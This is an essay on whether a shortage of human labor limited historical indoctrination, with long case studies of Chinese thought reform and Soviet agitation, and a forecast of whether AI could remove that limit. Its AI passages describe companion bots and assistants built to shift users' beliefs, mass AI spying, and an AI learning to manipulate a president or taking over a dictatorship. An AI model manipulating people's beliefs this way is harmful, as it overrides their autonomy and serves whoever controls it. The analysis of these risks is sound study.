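# The labor needed for indoctrination, and whether AI removes that limit

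## What is the claim that indoctrination was limited by labor?

Indoctrination is a sustained effort to make people hold a set of beliefs while shielding those beliefs from criticism. States, parties and religious movements have practiced it, and in the twentieth century some of them put very large numbers of people to work on it. Cellmates argued with a prisoner day after day, party volunteers explained the newspaper to a factory brigade, recruiters spent weeks befriending one student, and police officers ran networks of informants. The labor bottleneck is the claim that a shortage of such human time, more than anything else, limited how many people anyone could indoctrinate or watch. Several writers on artificial intelligence have concluded from this claim that the limit will disappear if software can do the work instead.

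The claim combines history with a forecast, and either can be true without the other. Labor may have been the limit in 1951 while AI remains a poor substitute for it. Or AI may do the work well and still convert few people, because something other than labor limited how many were converted.

### Terms

Thought reform, popularly called brainwashing in the West, was the Chinese Communist program of confession, group study and mutual criticism meant to remake a person's outlook. *A Report on Communist Brainwashing*, which CIA director Allen Dulles circulated, defines brainwashing as "involuntary re-education of basic beliefs" and adds that the technique is centuries old. Another CIA study, *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* (1956), calls the word "an unfortunate term" and discourages using it uncritically.

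One problem with the word is that it suggests a secret method. The CIA commissioned the neuropsychiatrists Harold Wolff and Lawrence Hinkle to look for one, and according to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*, they concluded in 1956 that Communist interrogation relied on traditional police techniques. A few technicians with a drug or device might have treated any number of prisoners, but ordinary methods take many hours of labor and usually require keeping the person confined.

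Conviction means believing the doctrine, while compliance means only acting and speaking as if one did. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) similarly distinguishes beliefs that strongly inform what people do from beliefs they profess to signal group membership. She thinks professed beliefs are probably easier to change and matter less, though the more people profess something for show, the more likely it is that some of them will take it seriously and act on it. Compliance can take little labor, since a credible threat produces it without any conversation. A shortage of people to do the talking therefore mainly limits conviction.

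### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A deep change of belief takes many hours of personal attention. Posters, broadcasts and brief encounters do not achieve it.
2. Those hours have to come from people with training in the doctrine, or from people the target trusts, and the organization has to be able to rely on them too.
3. Such people were few, and they had other work to do.
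4. AI can supply the hours cheaply.
5. So the number of people whom an indoctrinator can reach can grow, perhaps by a great deal.

Step 5 follows from the first four only if nothing else runs short soon after labor stops being scarce, a premise that advocates of the argument rarely state. Step 2 also combines time and trust, and a machine with unlimited time is not automatically trusted.

### Persuading, watching and enforcing

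"Labor" in this debate covers three kinds of work: persuading people, watching what they say and do, and enforcing compliance by arresting, guarding and punishing them. Most writers who make the argument focus mainly on one of these. Evidence about one kind does not carry over to the others, since a regime could automate all its wiretapping without getting any better at persuading people.

Barnes makes the claim about persuasion most plainly, writing that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". She credits many of the essay's ideas to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. She begins with evidence that brief contact achieves little. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, if any. Studies of propaganda and misinformation found measurable but small shifts, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. Only about 5 percent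 of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. But most of the interventions in those studies were also tiny, sometimes a few minutes of television a week. Friends and partners have far more time, and she thinks their influence is likely much larger. She thinks an AI that somebody talks to every day should be compared to an opinionated and charismatic spouse.

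The evidence is weakest for the influence of spouses. Barnes concedes that data on the influence of friends and partners are hard to get, and people tend to pick partners who already agree with them, which makes the influence look bigger than it is. So the first step of the argument relies on good evidence that short contact has little influence and a plausible guess that long contact has a lot. Nobody in this debate has measured how depth of belief changes with hours of attention.

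Barnes tried to define success with benchmarks. One is a companion bot, a chatbot persona fitted to one person. It passes if it has an even chance of forming an emotional bond with that person within months and of influencing their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would, with its controller choosing the opinions. Another is an assistant that people trust over their friends on questions they cannot check, and allow to filter their news. The hardest is an AI that a person trusts more than any other source for at least a few days, despite having been told that it may be lying. Barnes gave the first two a 30 percent chance each, and the third a 15 percent chance, of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. She made these estimates in 2021, before ChatGPT, and called them "very made-up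 numbers".

Watching people has a different history, because machines took over part of the work long ago. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, while a detective who spies on them reports what they said. Computers made surveillance easy because they record such facts as a by-product of ordinary use. A government could also tap a phone or break into it, but somebody still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. "Spying is limited by the need for human labor," Schneier wrote, and he expected AI to change that because it can summarize. On his account, governments had been able to collect conversations for years but lacked the labor to understand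 them all.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said while presenting his book *Nexus* that Hitler and Stalin had limited control over their subjects because they "could not follow everybody constantly", whereas AI needs no agents to do so, the Buenos Aires Times reported in *'Totalitarian potential'* (2024). His example is Romania under Nicolae Ceauşescu, which had twenty million people. Following all of them around the clock would have taken at least forty million agents, since agents have to sleep, and the secret police, the Securitate, had about forty thousand. Even with enough agents, somebody would have had to read and compare their reports, which would have come to 7.3 billion a year at one per citizen per day. The regime also distrusted its own agents, so adding more would have given it more people to watch.

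The calculation is persuasive evidence that a shortage of labor prevented total surveillance, but less persuasive evidence that it limited control. Harari himself says that the real power of the Securitate and the KGB lay in the fear that they might be watching, which made people careful whether or not anyone was. Fear therefore let these agencies influence many more people than they could watch. The shortage of watchers limited what the regimes knew about their people, but it is much less clear that it reduced compliance.

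More recently, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also describes a "dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of maintaining surveillance at scale, though it acknowledges that AI does not originate authoritarian practices.

Harari also makes a version of the claim about persuasion. In *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, Picciano summarizes a newspaper essay in which Harari worries about AI that can mass-produce intimate relationships, especially when it poses as human. Intimacy took recruiters the longest to build, so this worry is close to Barnes's point about a spouse.

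Rulers have always needed other people to do their enforcing. In *Watching the Watchers*, a study of the secret police and its masters, Thomson writes that autocrats delegate the elimination of their opponents to coercive agents. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He argues that AI-enabled autocracies would not have this limit.

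A separate claim is that rulers are limited by obedience rather than by hours of labor. A ruler with a million soldiers has plenty of labor, but the soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with machines would remove that risk as well as the need to pay wages. Amodei extends the worry to democracies, where AI tools "require so few people to operate" that a government might get around the safeguards that keep its security forces from being turned against its own people.

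Amodei's essay is also the broadest statement of the argument, since it covers all three kinds of work. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. An AI reading the country's communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so outright. And a personal AI agent that got to know someone over years could shape all of that person's opinions, which Amodei thinks would be dramatically more powerful than propaganda on a social network. His evidence for this last claim is the influence chatbots already have on some users, in the cases the press calls "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends". He reasons from these cases that much stronger systems could probably brainwash "many (most?) people". This is a large extrapolation, because people who fall in love with a chatbot sought its company and may be a poor guide to people who would rather leave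 it alone.

The "powerful AI" Amodei describes would run as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If he is right about this supply of labor, step 4 of the argument holds. But a copy that can write a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait while the person it is talking to reads, thinks and answers.

Replacing officials with software may have drawbacks for the ruler too. In the SpotMedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, the states and the press.

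### A bottleneck in numbers

A bottleneck is whichever input runs out first. An example with invented figures, which describe no real program, shows why that matters. Suppose an organization has 10,000 handlers, meaning people assigned to one target or a few, whom they befriend, instruct or supervise. Each works 1,500 hours a year, and each convert takes 500 hours of a handler's time. Then:

people reached in a year = 10,000 × 1,500 ÷ 500 = 30,000

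If AI made the hours 100 times cheaper, the same budget would buy enough of them for 3 million people instead of 30,000. But suppose the method works only in custody, on people who cannot leave and whose time, contacts and food others control. If there are 50,000 places and each person occupies one for a year, the method can reach at most 50,000 people a year, which is two thirds more than before labor became 100 times cheaper.

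| Invented case | People the hours would cover | Places in custody | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human handlers only | 30,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Hours 100 times cheaper, custody required | 3,000,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Hours 100 times cheaper, custody not required | 3,000,000 | no limit | 3,000,000 |
| AI hours free, but 100 of the 500 must be human; custody not required | 150,000 | no limit | 150,000 |

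In the first row, labor is the limit, and a historian who studied that organization would be right to say so. But that wouldn't mean cheap labor leads to millions of converts, because the next limit is only slightly higher.

The last row shows the limit on reach if some of the work has to stay human, such as the part that depends on a friend's presence in the room. If that part takes a fifth of the hours, AI can multiply reach by at most five, even if it does all the rest.

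Organizations could also save labor before AI. If one handler could teach ten people at once with no loss of effect, the 10,000 handlers would reach 300,000 people, provided there was room for them. The number of handler hours needed per convert therefore depends partly on the teaching method, and a program that looks short of staff may just be using its staff inefficiently.

The example also leaves out the target's own time. If the attention is one to one, 500 hours of a handler's time also takes 500 hours of the target's, or more than 80 minutes a day for a year. Captors can force a captive to spend those hours, but a target who isn't in custody has to want to spend them, and cheaper AI doesn't give that person any more time.

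The hundredfold saving is invented too, though one reply posted under Barnes's essay imagines a similar one, with AI cutting the cost of censorship by two orders of magnitude so that one censor does what once took hundreds or thousands. Barnes's own figures give a rough price for human conversation. She estimates that a company could pay people $20 an hour to chat with an AI to train it to persuade, and that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats, or 5 million hours. At that wage, the 500 hours in the example would cost $10,000 per convert with human handlers and, given the hundredfold saving, $100 with AI.

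### What would show that labor was the limit

The best evidence would be programs that worked where they had enough staff, but that their organizers cut back because they lacked staff. The programs must have convinced people, preferably in a way that lasted after they had gone home and nobody was checking. The cutback must have come while the organizers still wanted more converts and still had the buildings, money and audience. A party that shortened its courses because it had run out of instructors would fit, as would one whose reach jumped soon after it trained a new class of cadres, the officials and activists who carry out a party's work among the population.

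The claim would also be weaker if well-staffed programs had produced little conviction, or if organizers had stopped because the leadership changed its line, the cells were full or people stopped coming. Barnes mentions MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into mind control, as an attempt at extreme persuasion that achieved little, though her impression is that the agency did not run it especially well. Her optimistic scenario contains a test for the future. In it, authoritarian states have AI tutors and propaganda bots, but the tutors are not much better than existing state schools at conveying ideology, and the public sees through the bots. People follow the party line in public but keep their own opinions.

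Two difficulties recur in the historical record. The places with the most staff per person were often prisons, which also had complete control over the people they held, so it is hard to attribute the results to staffing levels alone. Many regimes also seem to have been content with compliance. A government that needed only obedience had little reason to find out how many people it could have convinced, so a small persuasion effort is weak evidence that it lacked the labor for a larger one.

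## Who did the work in Chinese thought reform?

Chinese thought reform is a good test of the labor argument because some people received thousands of hours of personal attention. Officials supplied only a small share of those hours. Most came from other prisoners or students who were also undergoing reform and cost the government little more than their food.

The most detailed account is *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, he interviewed twenty-five Westerners released from Chinese prisons and fifteen Chinese intellectuals who had left the mainland. He usually met the Westerners within days of their release, while their memories were fresh, and spent fifteen to twenty hours with each.

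### Dr. Vincent in prison

A French physician whom Lifton calls Dr. Charles Vincent had practiced in China for twenty years when five men with revolvers stopped him on a Shanghai street. They took him to a detention house and put him in a bare cell, eight feet by twelve, with eight Chinese prisoners. The prison had picked all eight for their progress in reform, and they hoped to earn merits toward their own release by reforming him. They sat him in the middle of the floor, formed a circle and took turns shouting that he was an imperialist and a spy. The prison called this a "struggle", and its official purpose was to "help" a man with his confession.

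Several hours later Vincent faced a judge, an interpreter and a secretary. The judge told him the government never arrested an innocent man, and questioned him for ten hours, until six in the morning. When Vincent still denied any crime, the judge ordered handcuffs, and ten minutes later ankle chains. Back in the cell, the other prisoners made him stand all day while they went on accusing him. With his hands cuffed behind his back, he had to eat like a dog, and someone else had to open his trousers when he needed to urinate.

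For eight days and nights, Vincent went back and forth between interrogation and struggle sessions without sleep. On the second night he invented an American spy ring, but he could not supply consistent details and the judge rejected the story. On the third he began to recite every conversation with friends that he could remember from his twenty years in China. By day he dictated the night's confession to another prisoner. The cell chief, also a prisoner, reported to officials every day on what Vincent said and did, and returned with instructions for handling him.

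After three weeks the judge wanted to hear about other people. Vincent listed everyone he had known in China, and within another two weeks he was denouncing them. About two months after his arrest he began describing his past from what the Communists called the "people's standpoint". For example, he had once told an American journalist about seeing the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery, and he now had to confess this as passing on military intelligence.

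Then his treatment suddenly improved. The chains came off, the judge let him sit down and told him the government only wanted to help him, and he could sleep eight hours a night. Three times he denied an alleged crime, and each time he spent another two or three days in chains.

Three weeks into this "leniency", Vincent joined the cell's group study, which filled ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist newspaper, book or pamphlet, then each man had to give his own opinion and criticize everyone else's. They also criticized one another's habits. Vincent was accused of wasting the people's money if he dropped a plate, and of "imperialistic expansion" if he took up too much room in his sleep. At first he only repeated the correct views. Over the following months he began to accept them and apply them to himself, though he told Lifton that this was "a special kind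 of belief", which he held partly to avoid trouble.

After more than a year of study, Vincent went through a new series of interrogations that reduced the mass of material he had confessed to eight crimes, all with some connection to real events. He studied for another fourteen months and became skilled at criticizing other prisoners. In his third year he revised the confession again and moved to a better wing, where he gave French lessons to prisoners and taught medical classes. After he had spent about three and a half years in custody, a judge sentenced him to three years, which he had already served, and the government expelled him.

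### Whose hours were they?

The year of study before the second series of interrogations and the fourteen months after it add up to about 26 months. Vincent put the talking in the cell at twelve hours a day. That gives:

26 months × 30.4 days × 12 hours ≈ 9,500 hours

The total would be 7,900 hours at ten hours a day and 12,600 at sixteen. A single handler working 1,500 hours a year, as in the previous section's invented example, would need more than six years to supply 9,500 hours for one prisoner.

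Nobody recorded how much time officials spent on Vincent, so this estimate is rough. If the judge, the interpreter and the secretary each sat with him for eight hours a night on sixty nights, which is probably too much, they spent 1,440 hours in total. If an official also spent half an hour a day on the cell chief's report, that comes to about 400 hours over 26 months. The report covered all nine men in the cell, so Vincent's share is about 44 hours. The later interrogations might add a few hundred more. Even then, officials would have spent less than a quarter as many hours on Vincent as he spent in group study.

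The judge and his staff also spent nearly all of that time on the prisoner's confession and hardly any on the study sessions, which were supposed to change his beliefs. They worked mainly on making him comply, and left his cellmates to do most of the persuading.

The prisoners' time was cheap because they had to be in the room anyway. When nine men criticize one another for an hour, every one of them is a target of the session and also part of its staff. So the usual sum, in which each convert uses up some of a handler's working year, doesn't apply. A cell could take in another prisoner without the prison having to hire anyone, as long as there was space on the floor. (This leaves out the guards, whom any prison would need.)

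Cellmates also did most of the watching. Lifton regards "milieu control" as the most basic feature of thought reform. It means controlling all of a person's communication, from what they see, hear, read, write and say to what they eventually feel able to say to themselves. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, the state does this with a two-way television screen. Lifton writes that the Chinese had "a human recording and transmitting apparatus", which he thinks gave them deeper psychological control. Vincent's cellmates kept a record of how many wrong thoughts he had. If he went a week without confessing one, they told him he was resisting his re-education.

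Group study in the cell may have saved labor without anyone having chosen it for that reason. The anonymous reviewer in the CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein*, which also discusses Lifton's book, believes that the methods grew out of practice, as the Russian and Chinese parties dealt with military and political needs over half a century.

### The revolutionary universities

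Thought reform was aimed mainly at Chinese people, not at Westerners in prison. For Chinese intellectuals, its most concentrated form was the revolutionary university, a residential course that usually lasted six months. Lifton describes one, North China University near Beijing, through a student leader he calls Mr. Hu. Hu had worked with the Communist underground for years and went there in 1949 hoping to find a place in the new order.

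The university had four sections. Three had more than a thousand students each, and Hu thought his own had about three thousand. A class of one hundred had a class head and three cadres, and was divided into ten groups of ten. For two weeks the cadres left the students alone to get to know one another, and Hu's group talked happily about their backgrounds and hopes. Then a well-known theorist gave the first course's only lecture, which lasted more than five hours and covered the development of society from the apes to communism. The students discussed it in their groups for weeks, virtually all day, every day, until the next course, which also had one lecture.

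Hu's group elected him leader because he knew more Marxism than the others. Once or twice a day, he and the other nine group leaders reported to a cadre on their members. He enjoyed the job at first, but the cadre began to ask less about Marxist theory and more about individual attitudes, and Hu realized that his job was to study the students. Some quiet members of the group turned out to belong to the Communist Party or its Youth Corps. They pushed the criticism harder and could report on Hu at their own meetings. Students now faced accusations based on what they had freely told each other in the first two weeks.

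At the end, every student wrote a life history of 5,000 to 25,000 Chinese characters, covering the family back two generations and usually denouncing the student's father. The other group members criticized it, sometimes for days, and each had to sign it before it could pass, so anyone who was too easy on a friend shared responsibility for it.

If the students studied ten hours a day for six months, each put in about 1,800 hours. Four staff working the same hours would have had 73 hours for each student. The table compares this with the guess for Vincent.

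| | Vincent's prison | Revolutionary university |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of group study per person | 9,500 | 1,800 |
| Officials' hours per person | 1,500, plus later interrogations | 73 |
| Officials' hours per hour of group study | at least 0.16 | 0.04 |

At this ratio, a university with 6,000 students would have needed only about 240 class heads and cadres. The program also trained its own future staff. The cadres had all been through thought reform as part of their training, and one purpose of the universities was to meet the new government's urgent need for personnel. If 4% of graduates had stayed on to teach, the program could have doubled in size every six months.

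But the government wanted these people elsewhere too. Officials came to Hu's graduation to recruit, and he got a job as a political worker and teacher with the army in North China. This fits the labor argument's claim that trained people were few and had other work to do. Even so, the shortage cannot have been very severe, because in the autumn of 1951 the government extended thought reform to intellectuals throughout the country. It began by calling three thousand professors and administrators to a meeting, where Premier Zhou Enlai spoke for five hours, and then had them form study groups. The campaign spread from the capital to every university in China.

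### Why cellmates were more persuasive than judges

The social psychologist Edgar Schein coined the term coercive persuasion for changing the beliefs of people who cannot leave. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker studied American civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned between 1950 and 1956. They interviewed fifteen people, looking for those who had felt the full force of the program and had either changed or successfully resisted. This sample can show how people changed but not how many did.

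Their model comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. It treats a belief as a balance between forces that push a person toward it and forces that push the other way. Someone may believe in always putting himself first because his father did and because it has worked, although he also wants people to like him and is afraid that they will retaliate. Small changes in these forces make no difference, since he finds ways to compensate. Changing the belief takes three stages:

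1. **Unfreezing** upsets the balance so far that the person wants to change.
2. **Changing** gives the person information, or somebody to imitate, that shows which way to go.
3. **Refreezing** fits the new belief into the rest of the person's life, with support from people whose opinion matters to them.

Officials could do much of the unfreezing, because they controlled the prisoner's food, sleep and mail and could threaten him with death or endless isolation. But a prisoner desperate to confess still had to find out what would satisfy his captors. The interrogators often wouldn't tell him, and most prisoners didn't believe the Communist newspapers. Schein and colleagues conclude that the "most significant source of information" was the prisoner's cellmates. These were usually Chinese who had already made acceptable confessions and were well on the way to reform, and the whole cell's progress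 depended on their convincing the newcomer.

In their account, the prisoner next came to identify with a cellmate. He had lost his sense of who he was because nobody around him accepted it, so he looked for an identity they would accept and found one in a cellmate. Often he discovered that they had something in common, such as an occupation or similar trouble with the Communists before their arrest. He began to see himself as that man would, even if he had first regarded him as an enemy, and only then did the accusations make sense to him.

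This helps to explain why a prisoner halfway through the change can be more persuasive than an official. A judge can demand a confession, but he has never had to make one, and a prisoner can't escape his situation by becoming a judge. A cellmate was recently in the same situation and has found a way out of it, and he is there all day to correct each attempt at a confession. Schein and colleagues add that a prisoner in a cell with several people was likely to find at least one he could identify with, while at least one of the others would probably see through any pretense.

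The halfway convert also has his own reasons to work hard at converting others. In Lifton's account, when the Chinese put a European who had confessed together with one who was still holding out, the man who had confessed wanted to help a fellow Westerner accept what he thought was inevitable, and he wanted credit with the authorities. He also needed to justify his own surrender, and having company made it easier to bear.

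Officials still mattered in some cases. Prisoners who wanted to argue rationally sometimes found that only the interrogator was worth talking to. One man whom Schein and colleagues interviewed had come to think of his cell as "a sort of home" and had accepted his cellmates' definition of espionage. Yet his deepest crisis came when he offered the judge a reworded confession that would also look harmless to Americans, and the judge reacted with cold hostility. This hostility may have hurt so much because he had already learned from his cellmates to judge himself by their standards.

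Cellmates were persuasive only if the prisoner thought they were sincere. Several people in the sample believed that everyone in the cell was playing a role. One of them saw the men who kicked, spat at and screamed at him as "ciphers", and the struggle sessions had almost no effect on him.

### What criticizing others did to the critic

Thought reform required everyone to take part rather than just listen. According to Schein and colleagues, this mattered because a prisoner who had denounced a close friend had to live with having done it, and the easiest way was to decide that the friend deserved it. That meant accepting at least some of the captors' standards. Because the prisoner came up with the justification himself, it was probably harder to dismiss than something he had heard in a lecture.

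Speaking the language of thought reform all day also had an effect. Hu told Lifton that after using the same pattern of words for so long "you feel chained", so that even your mistakes stay within the pattern. He had written his final life history against his will, but looking back, he could not say how much of it he had believed at the time.

But the effect may not last. Father Benet, a French Jesuit in another prison, led a group of Europeans in their study for more than a year. He told them that an enthusiastic show of reform was the only way to get out. He confessed to lurid sins, some of which he had clearly invented, and scolded the others for hours. According to Lifton, he apparently lost track of what was show and what was real. But at some point after his release he became an opponent of thought reform, and he worked to describe how it humiliates people and makes them betray themselves.

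Leading his group had the opposite effect on Hu of what the cadres wanted. Informing on its members disgusted him, and he became obsessed with hiding his growing hatred of the system. He soon left for Hong Kong. Taking part seems to have deepened whatever commitment a person already had, but it could also show a doubter up close how the program worked.

### How many people believed it?

Thought reform got confessions from all twenty-five Westerners. Lifton counted only one lasting convert among them, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, and heard of one or possibly two more among scores of other released prisoners. Three or four years later, most of the twenty-five were more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. If each of them took as much of the officials' time as Vincent did, officials spent nearly 40,000 hours to produce that one convert, in addition to the prisoners' own hours and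 many years of imprisonment.

Vincent started to change back almost at once. At dinner in Hong Kong with a retired merchant, he took the man for a Communist judge and admitted all his crimes. The next morning he wrote to his wife and denied them. "When I feel safe I am on one side", he told Lifton. When he saw a modern ship from his own country, he doubted what his cellmates had taught him about the country's poverty. Sometimes he missed the prison, where every discussion had led to a solution, but by the time he left for Europe he was angry at the Communists.

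The American prisoners followed a similar pattern. Schein and colleagues found deep and lasting changes in only a very small group. They worried more about the poor, felt guilty about small luxuries such as buying prints, and criticized the American economic and political system. None had transferred their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists. Refreezing accounts for much of this. Everyone in the cell supported the new beliefs, but hardly anyone at home did, so the beliefs lasted only where they suited the person's character or the people around them.

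No comparable figure exists for the Chinese who stayed in China, where the support continued. Lifton's fifteen Chinese subjects had all left, so the program had, almost by definition, failed with them. Hu thought that many of the youngest students were sincerely, even ecstatically, caught up in it, while some older ones were putting on a show to make up for their pasts. When the Party invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign of 1957, intellectuals who had been through years of thought reform criticized it severely. Almost all of them retracted their criticism when the Party turned on them. Lifton thinks that fear and some real guilt both played a part. He also thinks that repeated waves of thought reform made people more resentful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the program mainly needed more hours.

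### The Korean War camps

The Chinese also tried to indoctrinate the United Nations soldiers they captured in Korea, using what Lifton calls an export version of thought reform. Schein, then an Army psychologist, interviewed returning prisoners in 1953. Schein and colleagues report that he found the indoctrination "not very effective" but concluded that the Chinese were good at controlling the prisoners. The Chinese broke up the prisoners' social structure and so got a good deal of collaboration, most of it from men whose political beliefs had not changed.

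A shortage of instructors is one possible explanation. The instructors had to know both the doctrine and the foreign soldiers' language, and China in 1951 can't have had many such people to spare. But without a count of the instructors and their hours, this remains a guess.

Resistance must also explain part of it. The prisoners arrived with strong loyalties, and captured Marines felt guilty when they did something they thought a Marine should not do. Many men collaborated anyway, so loyalty to their units did not protect them from pressure in general.

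The camps probably also lacked peers who were further along in reform. The prison in Shanghai could put one Frenchman in with eight men who were far ahead of him, but soldiers captured together all started from the same point. The Chinese made this worse by teaching the prisoners to distrust each other. Distrust helps with control, and even with unfreezing, but in Schein's model a prisoner changes by identifying with someone, which is difficult when any friend may be an informer.

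According to recent archival work, the Chinese largely gave up on converting prisoners after mid-1951, two years before the armistice. The few changes of belief that Schein found in 1953 are therefore weak evidence of what a sustained effort might have achieved. The Chinese may have run out of people to teach the prisoners, but they may just as well have decided that conversion wasn't working, or that they didn't need it. A captured airman's false confession to germ warfare was useful propaganda whether or not he had become a Communist.

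### What ran short

Competent staff were scarce in some places. Schein and colleagues think only prisoners in reasonably well-run reform prisons were at all likely to change, and that the prisons farthest from Beijing often had poor personnel. In one small town, soldiers arrested a medical missionary and charged him with espionage because they mistook his staplers for telegraph keys and his transformer for a radio transmitter. He decided the Communists were hopeless, and nothing in prison changed his mind. In a badly run prison, the cellmates were also more likely to be opportunists or enemies of the regime. So a few capable officials made a large difference, mainly through the prisoners they chose and supervised.

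Better staffing would have brought more prisons up to the standard of Vincent's, but it may not have produced many more believers. Vincent spent thousands of hours in a well-run prison and began to have doubts within days of leaving. To maintain his new beliefs, the Chinese authorities would have had to hold him longer, or at least keep controlling whom he talked to. They could control their own citizens' contacts without locking most of them up. For foreigners, the need for custody was a tighter limit than staffing. Whether custody still takes as many people today is a separate question.

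Willing peers were harder to find than time or cells, as one group of six Europeans shows. The six, led for a time by Father Benet, shared a cell with eight Chinese prisoners and studied together in English for two and a half years. They were held in the same kind of custody as Vincent and had the same long sessions. But for the first three months, under an easygoing cell chief, they read the Communist text for a few minutes and then talked about philosophy, science and business. They also worked out a refutation of Marxism together.

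The officials responded by appointing a stricter cell chief, Benet, under whom the group nearly fell apart. One member, a German merchant, came to believe that the prisoners would convince the Communists only if they really felt guilty. But Benet's successor, a Dutch priest called Father Vechten, got the men to protect one another again. They gravely accused themselves of being "reactionary" for taking too long in the toilet. They used a mock French accent when saying "the people" in the Communist sense, so that the other Europeans would know they were acting. The Chinese had filled these men's days with group study, but for much of the time could not make them harm one another. An AI that could play a sincere cellmate would supply what was missing here, if prisoners could identify with a machine.

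## How many people did mass political agitation need?

Thought reform took thousands of hours per prisoner. The Soviet Communist Party wanted to reach everybody in the country, so it could spare little time for each person. It relied on agitators, usually unpaid party members who explained the party line face to face to small groups of fellow workers or neighbors. The Harvard sociologist Alex Inkeles described how they worked in *People under communism; Thought control in the Soviet Union*, a radio talk from the early 1950s. He had studied Soviet propaganda for years and directed research on a project that interviewed hundreds of people who had escaped to the West.

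### A factory break

An agitator in a factory gathered a small group during the rest period or around the change of shift. He might read aloud from the newspaper, describe a recent government decision, lead a discussion of what was wrong with the group's work, or urge everyone to work harder. Other agitators did the same on farms, in workers' dormitories and in apartment buildings.

Agitators also had to carefully record the questions people asked. Local officials collected these questions and were told to pass them up to the top of the party. The Soviet Union had no honest opinion polls at the time, so this was one of the few ways its leaders could learn what people thought. It worked poorly because agitators were also responsible for keeping opinion favorable in their own groups, and reporting discontent meant admitting they had failed. Many hid the truth or invented successes, and Inkeles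 doubted that the Kremlin had an accurate picture of the public mood.

He put the usual number of agitators at two million, rising to more than three million during big campaigns such as elections. The population was almost 200 million, which gives:

200 million ÷ 2 million = 100 people per agitator

200 million ÷ 3 million ≈ 67 people per agitator during a campaign

We don't know how many hours the agitators worked. If each gave two hours a week for fifty weeks, the total would be 200 million hours a year, the same as 133,000 full-time handlers working 1,500 hours each. Speaking to groups of twenty, the agitators could have given every Soviet citizen about twenty hours of agitation a year. Dr. Vincent spent that many hours in group study in his Shanghai cell in less than two days.

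Inkeles thought the small groups were worth the effort even where people had radios and newspapers. American research at the time indicated that group discussion changed attitudes more than radio or newspapers did. The agitator also gave people someone other than the country's leaders to be angry with.

### Who paid for the volunteers?

The party needed few paid staff to run all this. The political scientist Thomas Remington (1983), in *Soviet Public Opinion and the Effectiveness of Party Ideological Work*, estimated that 26,000 or 27,000 full-time party officials worked on ideology nationwide. That is about one for every 10,000 people, or six for each of the party's 4,500 or so territorial committees. A rural district typically had a department head, a deputy and two or three instructors.

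These officials spent much of their time briefing editors, writing reports and supervising volunteers. The volunteers included agitators, lecturers, people who gave briefings on current affairs, and "propagandists", the Soviet term for those who taught politics to adults. *The Challenges to Social Control in Brezhnev's Soviet Union, 1964–1982* (Sinitsyn, 2021) gives a figure of more than one million propagandists in the late 1960s and about twice as many by the mid-1980s. Two million would be about 75 for every paid official. Each level of the party supervised the level below, so no official had to deal with all of them directly.

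The party also had volunteers who helped manage the other volunteers. Remington estimates very roughly that there was one unpaid instructor for every three or four staff instructors. The unpaid instructors attended party schools, filled vacancies, and made up for a tight personnel budget.

Most people with public assignments did at least part of them on company time, and among engineers and technicians the share was well over 80 percent. This saved the party money on salaries but took working hours from the factories.

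The official totals also exaggerate how much work the volunteers did. In one city, sociologists added up the people each organization listed as holding public posts and got a number larger than the city's population. The full-time staff considered themselves severely overworked. They could barely keep up with the paperwork, and many left. The party had tried to relieve them with councils and commissions of volunteers, but one staff instructor wrote that his colleagues often called these a fiction. So the party was short of labor, but mainly of people who could organize the work and check that it was done.

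### China's propaganda network

The Chinese Communists built a similar system in about two years. On January 1, 1951, the Central Committee ordered every party branch to appoint propagandists, who did roughly the same work as Soviet agitators. Party committees from the district up to the province also had to appoint "reporters", more senior members who gave political speeches and led the propagandists.

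Personal contact made sense in China because print could not reach most people. Takaharu Hirano notes in *An Enquiry into the Construction of the Propaganda Network* that 484 million people lived in the countryside in 1949, against 58 million in towns. Newspapers were slow to reach the villages, and even in 1955 about 80 percent of people aged 15 to 45 could not read.

The network had 2.92 million propagandists by September 1952. By the end of that year it had 3.93 million, as well as 75,000 reporters, according to Zhu Zhigang's 2012 study of the network's rise and end, *试析建国初期宣传网的建立和撤销*. Hirano's population figures for 1949 and 1955 suggest about 580 million people in 1952, or about one propagandist for every 150 people.

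| | Number | People for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet agitators, about 1950 | 2 million | 100 |
| Soviet agitators during campaigns | 3 million | 67 |
| Soviet full-time ideological officials, early 1980s | 26,000–27,000 | about 10,000 |
| Chinese propagandists, end of 1952 | 3.93 million | about 150 |
| Heilongjiang province, April 1951 | 40,000 | 138 |
| Shanghai, April 1951 | 1,200 | about 4,500 |

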